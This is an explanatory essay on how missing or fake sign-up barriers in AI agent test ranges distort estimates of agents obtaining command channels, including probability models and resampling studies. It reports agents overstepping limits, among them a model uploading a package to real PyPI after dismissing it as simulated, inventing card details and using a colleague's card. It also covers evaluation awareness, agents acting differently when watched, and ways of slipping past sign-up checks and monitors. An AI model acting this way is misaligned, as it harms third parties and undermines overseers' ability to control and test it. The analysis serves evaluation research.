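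The other letter, also from a self-described agent, reports a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 477 sites that responded, 257 required a written application, and eight of those included an instruction meant to catch AI applicants. The other 220 may have had different checks or been closed to newcomers. Sign-up rules vary widely even within one network, and an agent that only needs somewhere to post can look for the least strict site.

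Some companies now want to let agents identify themselves openly. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* describes a draft standard that AWS supports in its browser for agents. The browser cryptographically signs each request, and the company protecting the website checks the signature against a list of trusted sources. If the website's owner allows verified bots, the agent may get in without a CAPTCHA. AWS doesn't say how many CAPTCHAs this removes.

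A signature doesn't entitle an agent to an account, because website owners can still block all bots, or admit a particular firm's agents but bar them from creating accounts. Singling out one firm's agents requires each AWS customer to have its own key, which AWS plans to introduce once the standard is final. Until then, a website can tell that an agent uses AWS's browser but not which customer sent it.

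Payment is moving in the same direction, because companies hope agents will shop for their users. Biometric Update reports a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions a year by 2030. The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, wants every agent that pays for something to have a verifiable identity and clear limits on what it may do. Each action should be traceable to a real person who can withdraw permission at any time. A proposal from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation would let others check which organisation an agent acts for by following a chain of digital credentials to a verified individual.

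These systems would make some channels easier to set up but harder to hide. An agent with an approved identity and a spending limit could rent a server without solving a puzzle, but the purchase would be traceable to the agent's owner. If investigators found the channel, the owner could cancel the permission, which might cut off every agent that relied on it. A criminal group could also lose its anonymity, unless it used a front company or someone else's credentials.

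That protection works only where a service requires identification. An agent trying to stay hidden can leave its requests unsigned and use a site that accepts them. The new credentials can also leak or be stolen like the old ones, and a channel that used one would be traced to the credential's owner, who might know nothing about it.

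## How does leaving out a barrier change a range's numbers?

Leaving out sign-up barriers raises a range's results, while leaving out routes lowers them. A simple probability calculation shows which error is larger in a given case, and why the answer can depend on what the researchers count.

### The chance of getting a channel

For each route, let *t* be the chance that an agent can run a command channel once it has access, and let *b* be the chance that it gets past the route's barriers. The agent must do both, so the route works with probability *t* × *b*. If a route has no barriers, *b* is 1.

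An agent that tries every route ends up without a channel only if all of them fail. If the routes are independent, meaning that the outcome on one doesn't change the odds on another, the chances of failure multiply:

real chance = 1 − (1 − *t*₁*b*₁) × (1 − *t*₂*b*₂) × …

There is one bracket for every route on the real internet. A range that omits the barriers sets every *b* to 1, and it has brackets only for the routes it contains:

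range's result = 1 − (1 − *t*₁) × (1 − *t*₂) × …

Leaving out a barrier raises *b* to 1, which can only increase the result, so a range with every real route but no barriers would overstate the real chance. Leaving out a route drops a bracket, which can only reduce the result, so a range with accurate barriers but too few routes would understate the chance. Most ranges probably make both errors.

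The errors cancel if the missing routes add exactly as much as the missing barriers would take away. Let *M* be the chance that at least one of the missing routes works. The condition for a correct result is then

*M* = 1 − [product of all (1 − *t*)] ÷ [product of all (1 − *tb*)]

where both products cover only the routes inside the range. If *M* is smaller than this, the range overstates the real chance. If *M* is larger, the range understates it.

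The condition also implies that as agents improve and *t* approaches 1, a range without barriers can understate their success rate by less. If agents can run a channel on one of the range's services every time, the range's result is 100%, which cannot be too low.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. The range contains two services, and three other routes exist only on the real internet.

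| Route | In the range? | *t* | *b* | *t* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | Yes | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Second service | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Someone else's account | No | – | – | 0.30 |
| Site that needs no account | No | – | – | 0.25 |
| Help from a person | No | – | – | 0.40 |

Without barriers, the range's result is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Using the real pass rates would lower it to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Including the three missing routes as well raises it to 1 − 0.72 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 0.77.

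The range therefore overstates the real chance by 13 percentage points. Someone who considered only the barriers would have estimated the error at 62 points. If the range's builders added accurate barriers but no new routes, the range would be more realistic, but its main result would fall to 0.28, which is 49 points too low and a larger error than before.

A range that contained only the second service would give 0.50, which understates the real chance by 27 points. The larger range's errors would cancel only if more routes were missing. The three missing routes give an *M* of about 0.69, and the condition above requires 0.86. Two more missing routes with a 34% chance each would raise the real chance to the reported 0.90.

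### Routes that fail together

The formula assumes that an agent tries every route and that its failures are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. An agent whose network address has a bad reputation may fail the checks at several services, and one without money will fail wherever it has to pay. A model that refuses to open accounts will get none, however weak the checks are. Kinniment and colleagues supplied ready-made accounts partly to keep one such weakness from affecting most of their tasks.

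Engineers face the same problem with backup systems. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that at least one of two providers works. It warns that providers in the same region, or with the same model and data, may fail from a common cause.

The result in this example changes a lot under other assumptions. If an agent that gets through on a weaker route would always have got through on the best one too, the extra routes add nothing, and the real chance is that of the best route, 0.40. If the agent instead picks one of the five routes at random and gives up when it fails, its chance is the average of the five, 0.25.

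| Assumption | Real chance | Range with both services reports | Range with the second service reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every route, failures unrelated | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Tries every route, success overlaps fully | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Tries one route at random | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The range with one service understates the real chance in the top row and overstates it in the other two, although the pass rates don't change. Whether a small range understates or overstates the chance therefore depends on how persistent the agents are and how much their failures overlap. A range with a single service can't measure either factor. Claude Mythos 5 tried many email providers before it got its PyPI account, so at least some current agents seem closer to the top row than to the bottom one.

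### Many agents, one account

Agents can also share login details, as they did with the GitHub account in AISI's ranges, so one account may be enough for a whole group. If 20 agents each have a 5% chance of opening an account, there is about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Sharing then raises the average number of agents with access from 1 to about 13. A range that gives every agent an account skips both the sign-up and the sharing.

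The 64% figure depends on the agents failing independently, and copies of one model often don't. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 short missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model made their failures less correlated, but using a model from a different company made no clear further difference.

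*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of a model interpret a teammate's play in the card game Hanabi. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. These were reasoning errors, so the figures don't apply to sign-up. But sign-up can also make agents fail together, because a service that bars an email provider bars every agent that uses it.

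A simple way to include a common cause is to split failures into shared and separate ones, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does for groups of three agents. An individual agent has the same 5% chance in each of these cases.

| How the 5% comes about | Chance that at least one of 20 agents gets an account |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 64% |
| The service blocks all 20 half of the time; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 44% |
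| The service blocks all 20 nine times in ten; otherwise each has a 50% chance | 10% |

Agents that try different things should get results closer to the top row. *DIANOIA* (2026) treats the independent formula as a baseline and recommends giving agents different roles so that their failures overlap less. Twenty agents trying 20 different services would probably do better than 20 copies filling in the same form.

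Sharing an account avoids most of the sign-up checks but makes rate limits more of a problem. Twenty agents that check for messages once a minute make 1,200 requests an hour through one account. If the service allows 600, each agent can check only every two minutes. The 41 Hugging Face machines that OpenAI's agents controlled checked for commands every five seconds, or about 29,500 requests an hour if all were active at once. In the formula, *t* falls as the group grows, so the result of a two-agent test in a range without rate limits may be accurate for that group but badly wrong if applied to two hundred agents.

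### Retries, time and money

A persistent agent can also retry a check it has failed. With a pass rate of 25%, one attempt will usually fail, but 16 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If a service allows that many, leaving out the check makes little difference to whether the agent eventually gets an account. The agent does get one sooner, however, because it needs one attempt instead of an average of four.

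Retries help less when the 25% is an average over easy and hard checks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, or 35% on average. If every task had a 35% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but with this mixture it happens 92% of the time.

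Real mixtures can be more extreme. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), agents based on a small model failed 76 of 128 tasks in all 16 runs. They may have failed a few of those tasks through bad luck, since an agent with a 10% chance of success fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But on most of them, another attempt would probably have failed too. An agent with no identity document may likewise fail an identity check however often it tries.

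How much progress the agent loses when it fails also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks in which an agent keeps its progress after a failure with tasks in which it must start again. Suppose an account requires three checks in a row and the agent passes each one 30% of the time. It needs 10 attempts on average if it keeps its progress, but about 51 if every failure sends it back to the start. Real sign-ups fall somewhere between these cases. An agent still has a working mailbox after a failed phone check, but it may have to start again if its account is suspended.

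Whether failures erase a model's progress makes a large enough difference to affect safety claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages of a task. Under their assumptions, if failures erase all progress, these results give 97.5% confidence that a model's chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, that falls to only 10 attempts. The calculation assumes that no other route to the goal exists.

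Time limits restrict how many routes an agent can try. In the invented example, an agent with time for two routes has a 28% chance if it starts with the two services and a 58% chance if it picks the two best routes. Sign-up also takes time that the agent would otherwise spend running the channel, as Mythos 5's long search for an email address did in the PyPI run.

Testers' limits on compute can hide part of this effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models gain more from large compute budgets, so a test that stops early can understate what they can do. In a range with no barriers and a small compute budget, the agent gets a command channel too easily but may have too little time to use it.

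Because the pass rate also depends on what the agent can pay, a value of *b* means little unless it comes with a budget.

### Any channel, a fast one, or one that lasts

The same range can be roughly right about one quantity and badly wrong about another.

| What the researchers count | Effect of leaving out barriers | Effect of leaving out routes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents get any channel | Looks too likely | Looks too unlikely |
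| Time to the first channel | Looks too short | Looks too long if a missing route is quicker |
| Number of accounts | Looks too high | Looks too low if agents could also take over accounts |
| Days a channel survives | Looks too long | Looks too short if agents could switch to another route |

Barriers affect how many accounts an agent gets much more than whether it gets any channel. If an agent makes 20 independent sign-up attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, it has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one account but only about a 1.4% chance of getting ten or more. In a range without checks, it would get 20 accounts from 20 attempts. The range would be nearly right for two agents that need one shared mailbox, but far off for a spam campaign that needs hundreds of identities.

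How long an account lasts depends on what happens after sign-up. If a service has a 10% chance of suspending an account each day, 48% of accounts last a week and 4% last 30 days. In a range without suspensions, every account lasts until the test ends.

Agents can replace a suspended account, so replacement speed also matters. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the standard formula for the share of time that a system is available, which is its average working time divided by the sum of its average working and repair times. Suppose each account lasts one hour. If a replacement takes ten hours, the channel is open 9% of the time. If the range has no sign-up checks and a replacement takes one minute, the channel is open 98% of the time. The range would then greatly overstate how reliable the channel is, even if it imitated suspensions perfectly.

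### Scoring agents by milestones

Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones because agents seldom complete all of it. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed starting an agent from a prepared state at each milestone, measuring its success there and combining the results. In the simplest version of this method, the chance of finishing the task is the chance of reaching the first milestone, times the chance of reaching the second from the first, and so on.

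A range with ready-made accounts is a test of this kind that starts at the second milestone. It measures *t*, and multiplying by a pass rate from another study gives *t* × *b* for that route. This is a reasonable use, but it relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that success from a prepared state is a fair guide to success from the states agents reach by themselves. The test doesn't check this assumption. An account that an agent opened an hour ago, after failed attempts and from a suspicious network, may face tighter limits than one researchers created in advance, so *t* is probably lower after a real sign-up.

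Milestones can also make a task look harder than it is. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task when agents had to pass every milestone in order, and on seven when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low because agents had reached the answer by paths that the milestones did not include. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and newer agents may well find more of these paths. A route missing from a range has the same effect as a path missing from the milestones.

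The choice of score determines how visible a barrier would be. For The Last Ones, AISI reports both the average number of steps models complete and how many attempts finish the whole range. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

Suppose an agent always completes all 32 steps, and the builders then add a sign-up check before step 21 that it passes 25% of the time. The share of runs that complete every step falls from 100% to 25%, but the average number of steps completed falls only from 32 to 23. If the check came before step 1, the average would fall to 8. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the late check hardly mattered, although it stops three-quarters of runs from finishing.

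### Does a range's result carry over to the internet?

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates internal validity (whether a score reflects what an agent can do in the test) from external validity (whether that ability carries over to real use). It lists CAPTCHAs among the obstacles that hold web agents back even as their other abilities improve. It also notes that the boundary between the two kinds of validity depends on the claim being made. A range without sign-up can have high internal validity for whether an agent can run a command channel and still be a poor guide to whether the agent could get one in real use.

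*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities that could help AI systems escape human control, and rated none high on external validity. Two of the studies, one of them AISI's RepliBench, were about self-replication. Their results conflicted, and neither tested a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

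Uuk and colleagues think this gap may lead to systematic underestimates of real-world risk. That could be true of missing routes, but missing barriers lead to overestimates, so you can't tell from low external validity alone which way to correct a result.

Researchers comparing simulations with reality have found errors in both directions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study of customer-service agents that replaced simulated customers with real people. The simulation had made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

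*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control smart-home devices. A simulator marked all 240 trials with lights as passes, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case they shared, because both had the same blind spots. Two ranges that omit sign-up could likewise agree with each other and both be wrong.

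Running more tests doesn't help either. A 90% result from 100 independent runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 10,000 runs would reduce it to 0.3. But if the real chance is 77%, the larger test would still give an answer near 90%. Milletarì and Kundu similarly argue that more attempts at a benchmark cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Fewer traces for detectors

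Researchers also use ranges to test whether monitoring software notices agents that communicate. An agent that struggles to open an account leaves a trail of failed CAPTCHAs, confirmation emails and repeated visits to sign-up pages. If the range has no such pages, the software can detect only the messages, so it may look less effective than it would be in practice.

Suppose a monitor detects 30% of channels from their messages alone, and each sign-up attempt has an independent 10% chance of triggering an alert. An agent that makes eight attempts would trigger at least one sign-up alert 57% of the time, which would raise overall detection from 30% to 70%. Some of those alerts would come before the channel existed, when it is easier to stop.

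Here too, leaving out a route has the opposite effect from leaving out a barrier. An agent that uses someone else's account leaves no sign-up trail, so the monitor would still catch it only 30% of the time. If half of the agents did this, overall detection would be 50%. A range that contained only services with sign-up checks would overstate detection at 70%.

Other features of a range can also make its defenders look more effective than they are. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that it probably overestimated detection, because its attackers often weren't stealthy even though they were instructed to be. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. For tests of command channels, those defenders would need realistic sign-up traffic to monitor, including sign-ups by ordinary employees. In a range with no other users,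 every new account is suspicious, and the defenders never have to tell an agent's account from an employee's.

Traces are useful only if someone can see them and is looking for them. A failed CAPTCHA is visible to the service, but the organisation running the agent may see only ordinary web traffic. In its July 2026 incident, AISI got its first alert when data left a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff found the agent's activity on GitHub only when they reviewed the run.

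## Does a missing or fake check change how the agent behaves?

The calculations so far assume that an agent acts the same way in a range as it would on the real internet. But a missing or unconvincing sign-up check can make the agent suspect that it is in a test. It may then do things it would otherwise refuse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual, because it thinks somebody is judging it.

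*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) warns evaluators about both effects, which come from slightly different beliefs. An agent can notice that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone built them to judge it. *Trilemma* (2026) counts such agents separately, and most of them had noticed that the clock moved forward each time they used a tool. A sign-up form that accepts any six digits as a phone code could lead an agent to decide that the whole site is fake, or that researchers want to see whether it will make up a code.

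This adds a third factor to the formula for getting a channel, the chance *a* that the agent tries a route at all. For the first service in the earlier example, *t* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.25. Suppose the agent would try it 30% of the time on the real internet. The real chance is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 6%. If a calibrated but fake-looking check leads the agent to try 90% of the time, the range's result is 18%. If the agent instead acts as though it is being watched and tries only 10% of the time, the result is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a range with exactly the right pass rate can still be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

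### "Smells like the REAL internet"

Claude Mythos 5's run on PyPI includes the clearest example of an agent treating a sign-up check as evidence that its environment is real. When the model saw bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

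Anthropic's first report, in July, partly excused the model on the grounds that ranges often contain realistic details, so a realistic-looking target isn't clear evidence that an agent has left the range. But in its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the model's reading of the evidence was biased. The researchers showed each result that the model had received from its tools, without any of the preceding events, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

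The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers put the question to the copies directly, whereas the model in the run had no such prompt. Even among the results it classified, though, the model in the run labelled only about 1.5% as real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise a real website, but something about its situation in the run kept it from doing so.

This seems to be partly because the model had already chosen a plan. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The same CAPTCHA might therefore be a much stronger cue at the start of a run than a thousand actions later.

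While paused at the bot protection, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In the same answer, it promised to abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification, but that promise is weak evidence of what it would do, because it had just met genuine bot protection and carried on. In other cases where the model admitted some risk of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

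Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. When Mythos 5 entered a test card number at the payment page, it wrote that the checkout was simulated, but one of these tools described a real checkout page. That tool gave a similar result for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

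Anthropic also ran one of its monitors for reckless behaviour on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept explaining in its reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A range that looks fake may therefore also distort tests of monitoring software that reads the agent's reasoning.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

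Anthropic used resampling to test whether cues like these affect what a model does. The researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model saw, and let the model continue many times. They compared how often it took a harmful action with and without the edit. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the responses from the websites and machines.

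For Mythos 5, the researchers chose two points, one where it was exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to its plan for PyPI. They added details such as genuine or fake security certificates. At the later point, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, and it went after systems outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations whichever evidence it saw. In one continuation, it noted that it seemed to be looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

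Anthropic ran similar tests on two other incidents. In one, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. The table shows the share of continuations in which each model carried on. The researchers defined carrying on differently for each model, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

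| Model | What the researchers changed | Carried on before the change | Carried on after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs of a real system | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs of a fake system | About 45% | About 45% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
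| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from its operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

Hints about realism had little effect on any of the three models, but plain statements had a large effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. In another test, the research model similarly left the real targets alone when given unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, but it always began looking for simulated ones.

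A CAPTCHA or phone check only hints that the agent is on the real internet. On this evidence, a more convincing copy of one might change how often Mythos 5 mentions the real internet without changing what it does. A range can't tell the agent outright that it is on the real internet, because that would be false.

Opus 4.7's results suggest that leaving out a sign-up page may also remove a reason for an agent to stop. The model had already identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission, and the notice forbidding access mostly corrected that assumption. (Nearly all of the remaining 23% only read pages or data.) Real sign-up pages usually come with terms of service that also set limits, such as GitHub's rule that only humans may create accounts. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rule in the small print would have the same effect as a prominent notice.

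Resampling has several weaknesses. The edits and made-up responses can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. The model also starts each continuation with a long record of its own earlier misconduct, and may continue the pattern. Anthropic found direct evidence of this. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Language models did most of the grading, so Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the percentages. All the continuations for each model also branch from a single transcript, however many the researchers run.

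Later evidence makes the effect of plain statements less certain. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports on AISI's October analysis of the attack on an open-source project. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Momentum might explain the difference from Anthropic's result, or the model might treat websites and people separately. In the original run, according to iTnews, the agent reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real" but apparently still concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise. AISI said in its incident report that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

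If a model can believe that a site is real but that everyone on it is an actor, even a perfect sign-up page would convince it only that the site is real.

### A replication with nothing real in it

To study the behaviour in more than a few transcripts, Anthropic set up a simulated internet with capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Such actions included faking an identity, planting a malicious package and deceiving someone.

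Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action after saying that both the infrastructure and the people it met were real. In 76% of its harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it called the infrastructure real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that a fake setting makes agents more willing to misbehave, for two reasons. First, the models were right that everything was simulated, and there was no real version to compare with, so the experiment can't show how many of them would have held back if they had believed the site was real. Second, the belief may be an excuse for the misbehaviour rather than its cause. A model trying to finish its task may decide that the obstacles are fake because that lets it continue, as Mythos 5 probably did on PyPI.

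The 82% is also likely to be higher than in an ordinary range. An automated auditor ran each test and tried to draw out bad behaviour. It also wrote the messages from supposed humans, which may have read as if a language model wrote them and so revealed that the scenario was a test.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions when they did conclude this. An unconvincing check would therefore probably distort their results less than Mythos 5's.

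### Made-up card numbers on mock websites

The most direct evidence about the barriers themselves comes from training. Anthropic found cases where models learning to use computers were given broken tasks on mock websites, so the intended solution wasn't available. Some models guessed large numbers of passwords, bypassed logins or submitted false personal and financial information, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the site was fake. Mythos 5 once lacked a card's security code and made one up. Another time, it used a colleague's card it had access to and bought a ticket without clear permission, noting that this was a sandbox anyway.

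Such cases occurred in only about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, although most episodes probably gave it no card form or login to abuse. They became less common as training went on. They show that a mocked payment barrier can lead an agent to do something it recognises as wrong in real life. They also suggest that the habit can carry over to real payment pages, such as the one in the PyPI run.

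Many agents have practised on services without barriers. *CUA-Gym* (2026) provides mock applications for training agents to use computers, modelled on well-known chat, office, shopping and cloud products. Its designers deliberately removed every sign-in step and replaced payment processing with a simple stand-in. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation when unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. An agent trained this way might take a missing sign-up page as a sign of a mock website, or it might not notice that the page is missing.

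### Behaving well for the examiner

Researchers studying whether models recognise tests have mostly worried about the opposite effect, that a model behaves well in the test and worse afterwards. Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors.

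These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models mentioned this possibility extremely rarely in its tasks, but cautions that they may be aware without revealing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution, since all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones.

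It's less clear that recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. When researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. Models that talk about being tested also tend to behave more safely, though this could be because newer models are both better at spotting tests and better trained. But a study of open-weight reasoning models found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

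Some of the disagreement may come from conflating recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between the three. Mythos 5 on PyPI shows why, because the researchers could change the model's statements about its surroundings without changing its actions.

Telling Mythos 5 that its operators wouldn't see its reply had a small effect, but only on its answers. It then admitted 27% of the time that its actions might cause real harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

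Evaluators take seriously the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to interpret an absence of failures alongside the company's findings on the model's awareness of being tested. An agent that declines to invent an identity for an obviously fake sign-up form in a range might still invent one for a real form.

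For hacking exercises with a persistent model like Mythos 5, the evidence suggests that a fake-looking setting makes agents bolder. The harmful runs in the replication, the invented card details and the research model's response to a plain statement all support this. But they are only weak evidence about sign-up checks, because researchers didn't change a check on its own in any of these cases. The closest test added realistic or fake details to the PyPI transcript, which didn't change Mythos 5's actions. The choice of model probably matters far more. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the GitHub run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

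### Would a better imitation help?

No published experiment seems to vary only the realism of a sign-up page or identity check. The closest comparison is *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early tests, the agents worked out that they were in a simulation from equipment readings of zero, placeholder crew names, and two consecutive readings with the same timestamp. The researchers corrected these flaws and also replaced timestamps that counted up from the start of the simulation. The agents then stopped describing their surroundings as simulated in their reports. The study notes that this shows only what the agents wrote in those reports, and doesn't guarantee that they believed the habitat was real.

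All of those clues were small mistakes that a mocked sign-up page could easily contain, such as a confirmation email that arrives instantly or a phone code that is always the same. They are easy to fix, but an agent can find clues elsewhere. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Even a flawless CAPTCHA is unlikely to convince an agent that the sign-up is real if it already knows who runs the sandbox.

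Researchers could measure the effect of a check by running the same agents in three versions of one range: with no check, with an obviously fake one and with a realistic one. The two checks would need the same pass rate, so that any difference between their results came from the agents' conduct and not from how hard each check was to pass. The version without a check would show whether agents behave differently when there is no check than when there is an obviously fake one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fake identities from 30% to 40% of runs, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 runs of each version, whereas AISI's July exercise had 122 runs in total, across seven models.

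## How can a range represent these barriers without touching real services?

A closed range can include a sign-up page that rejects some agents, as long as the range's builders decide how often and why it rejects them. Malware researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the 2000s, and several of their solutions and mistakes are relevant to testing AI agents.

### Running malware safely

Researchers usually have to run a malicious program to find out what it does. If it has full internet access, it may send spam or attack strangers, but without any access it can't reach the server that sends its commands and often does nothing worth studying. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a "farm" of deliberately infected machines that they ran for six years to manage this trade-off.

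The researchers first ran each new program with every outside connection blocked. A stand-in server accepted whatever the program sent but gave no meaningful reply, which let the researchers see what the program was trying to do. They then allowed one narrow kind of traffic, such as web requests that matched the program's way of asking for commands, and ran the program again. They repeated this until the program could receive commands while its attacks stayed inside the farm.

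The farm also had a fake mail server that could randomly drop an adjustable share of connections. In one activity report, two spam programs tried to connect to it about 145,000 and 281,000 times, and roughly 65% of each program's attempts succeeded. If the drop rate had been taken from real mail servers, this would have been a calibrated barrier.

Getting the details right was harder. The fake server at first followed the official rules for email too closely, so some spam programs connected many times without sending a message. The connection counts looked normal, so the researchers found the problem only when they checked for message content. A copied sign-up form could go wrong in the same way, for example by rejecting phone numbers in a format that the real service accepts, which would make agents look less capable than they are.

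Another family of spam programs stopped working because the fake server didn't greet them as Google's mail server does. The researchers let one test message through to Gmail, and their machines were blocklisted because Google recognised a telltale word in the program's greeting. They then stopped allowing even harmless-looking test messages. Later, they had the fake server fetch greetings from real ones, but warned that such fixes could turn into an arms race.

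AI agents can spot many more kinds of fake than these programs could, but they are easier to study in one respect. Malware needs instructions from a criminal's server, whereas an agent gets its task from the researchers and needs only a connection to its model. Closing the range completely therefore probably reduces realism less for agents than it did for malware.

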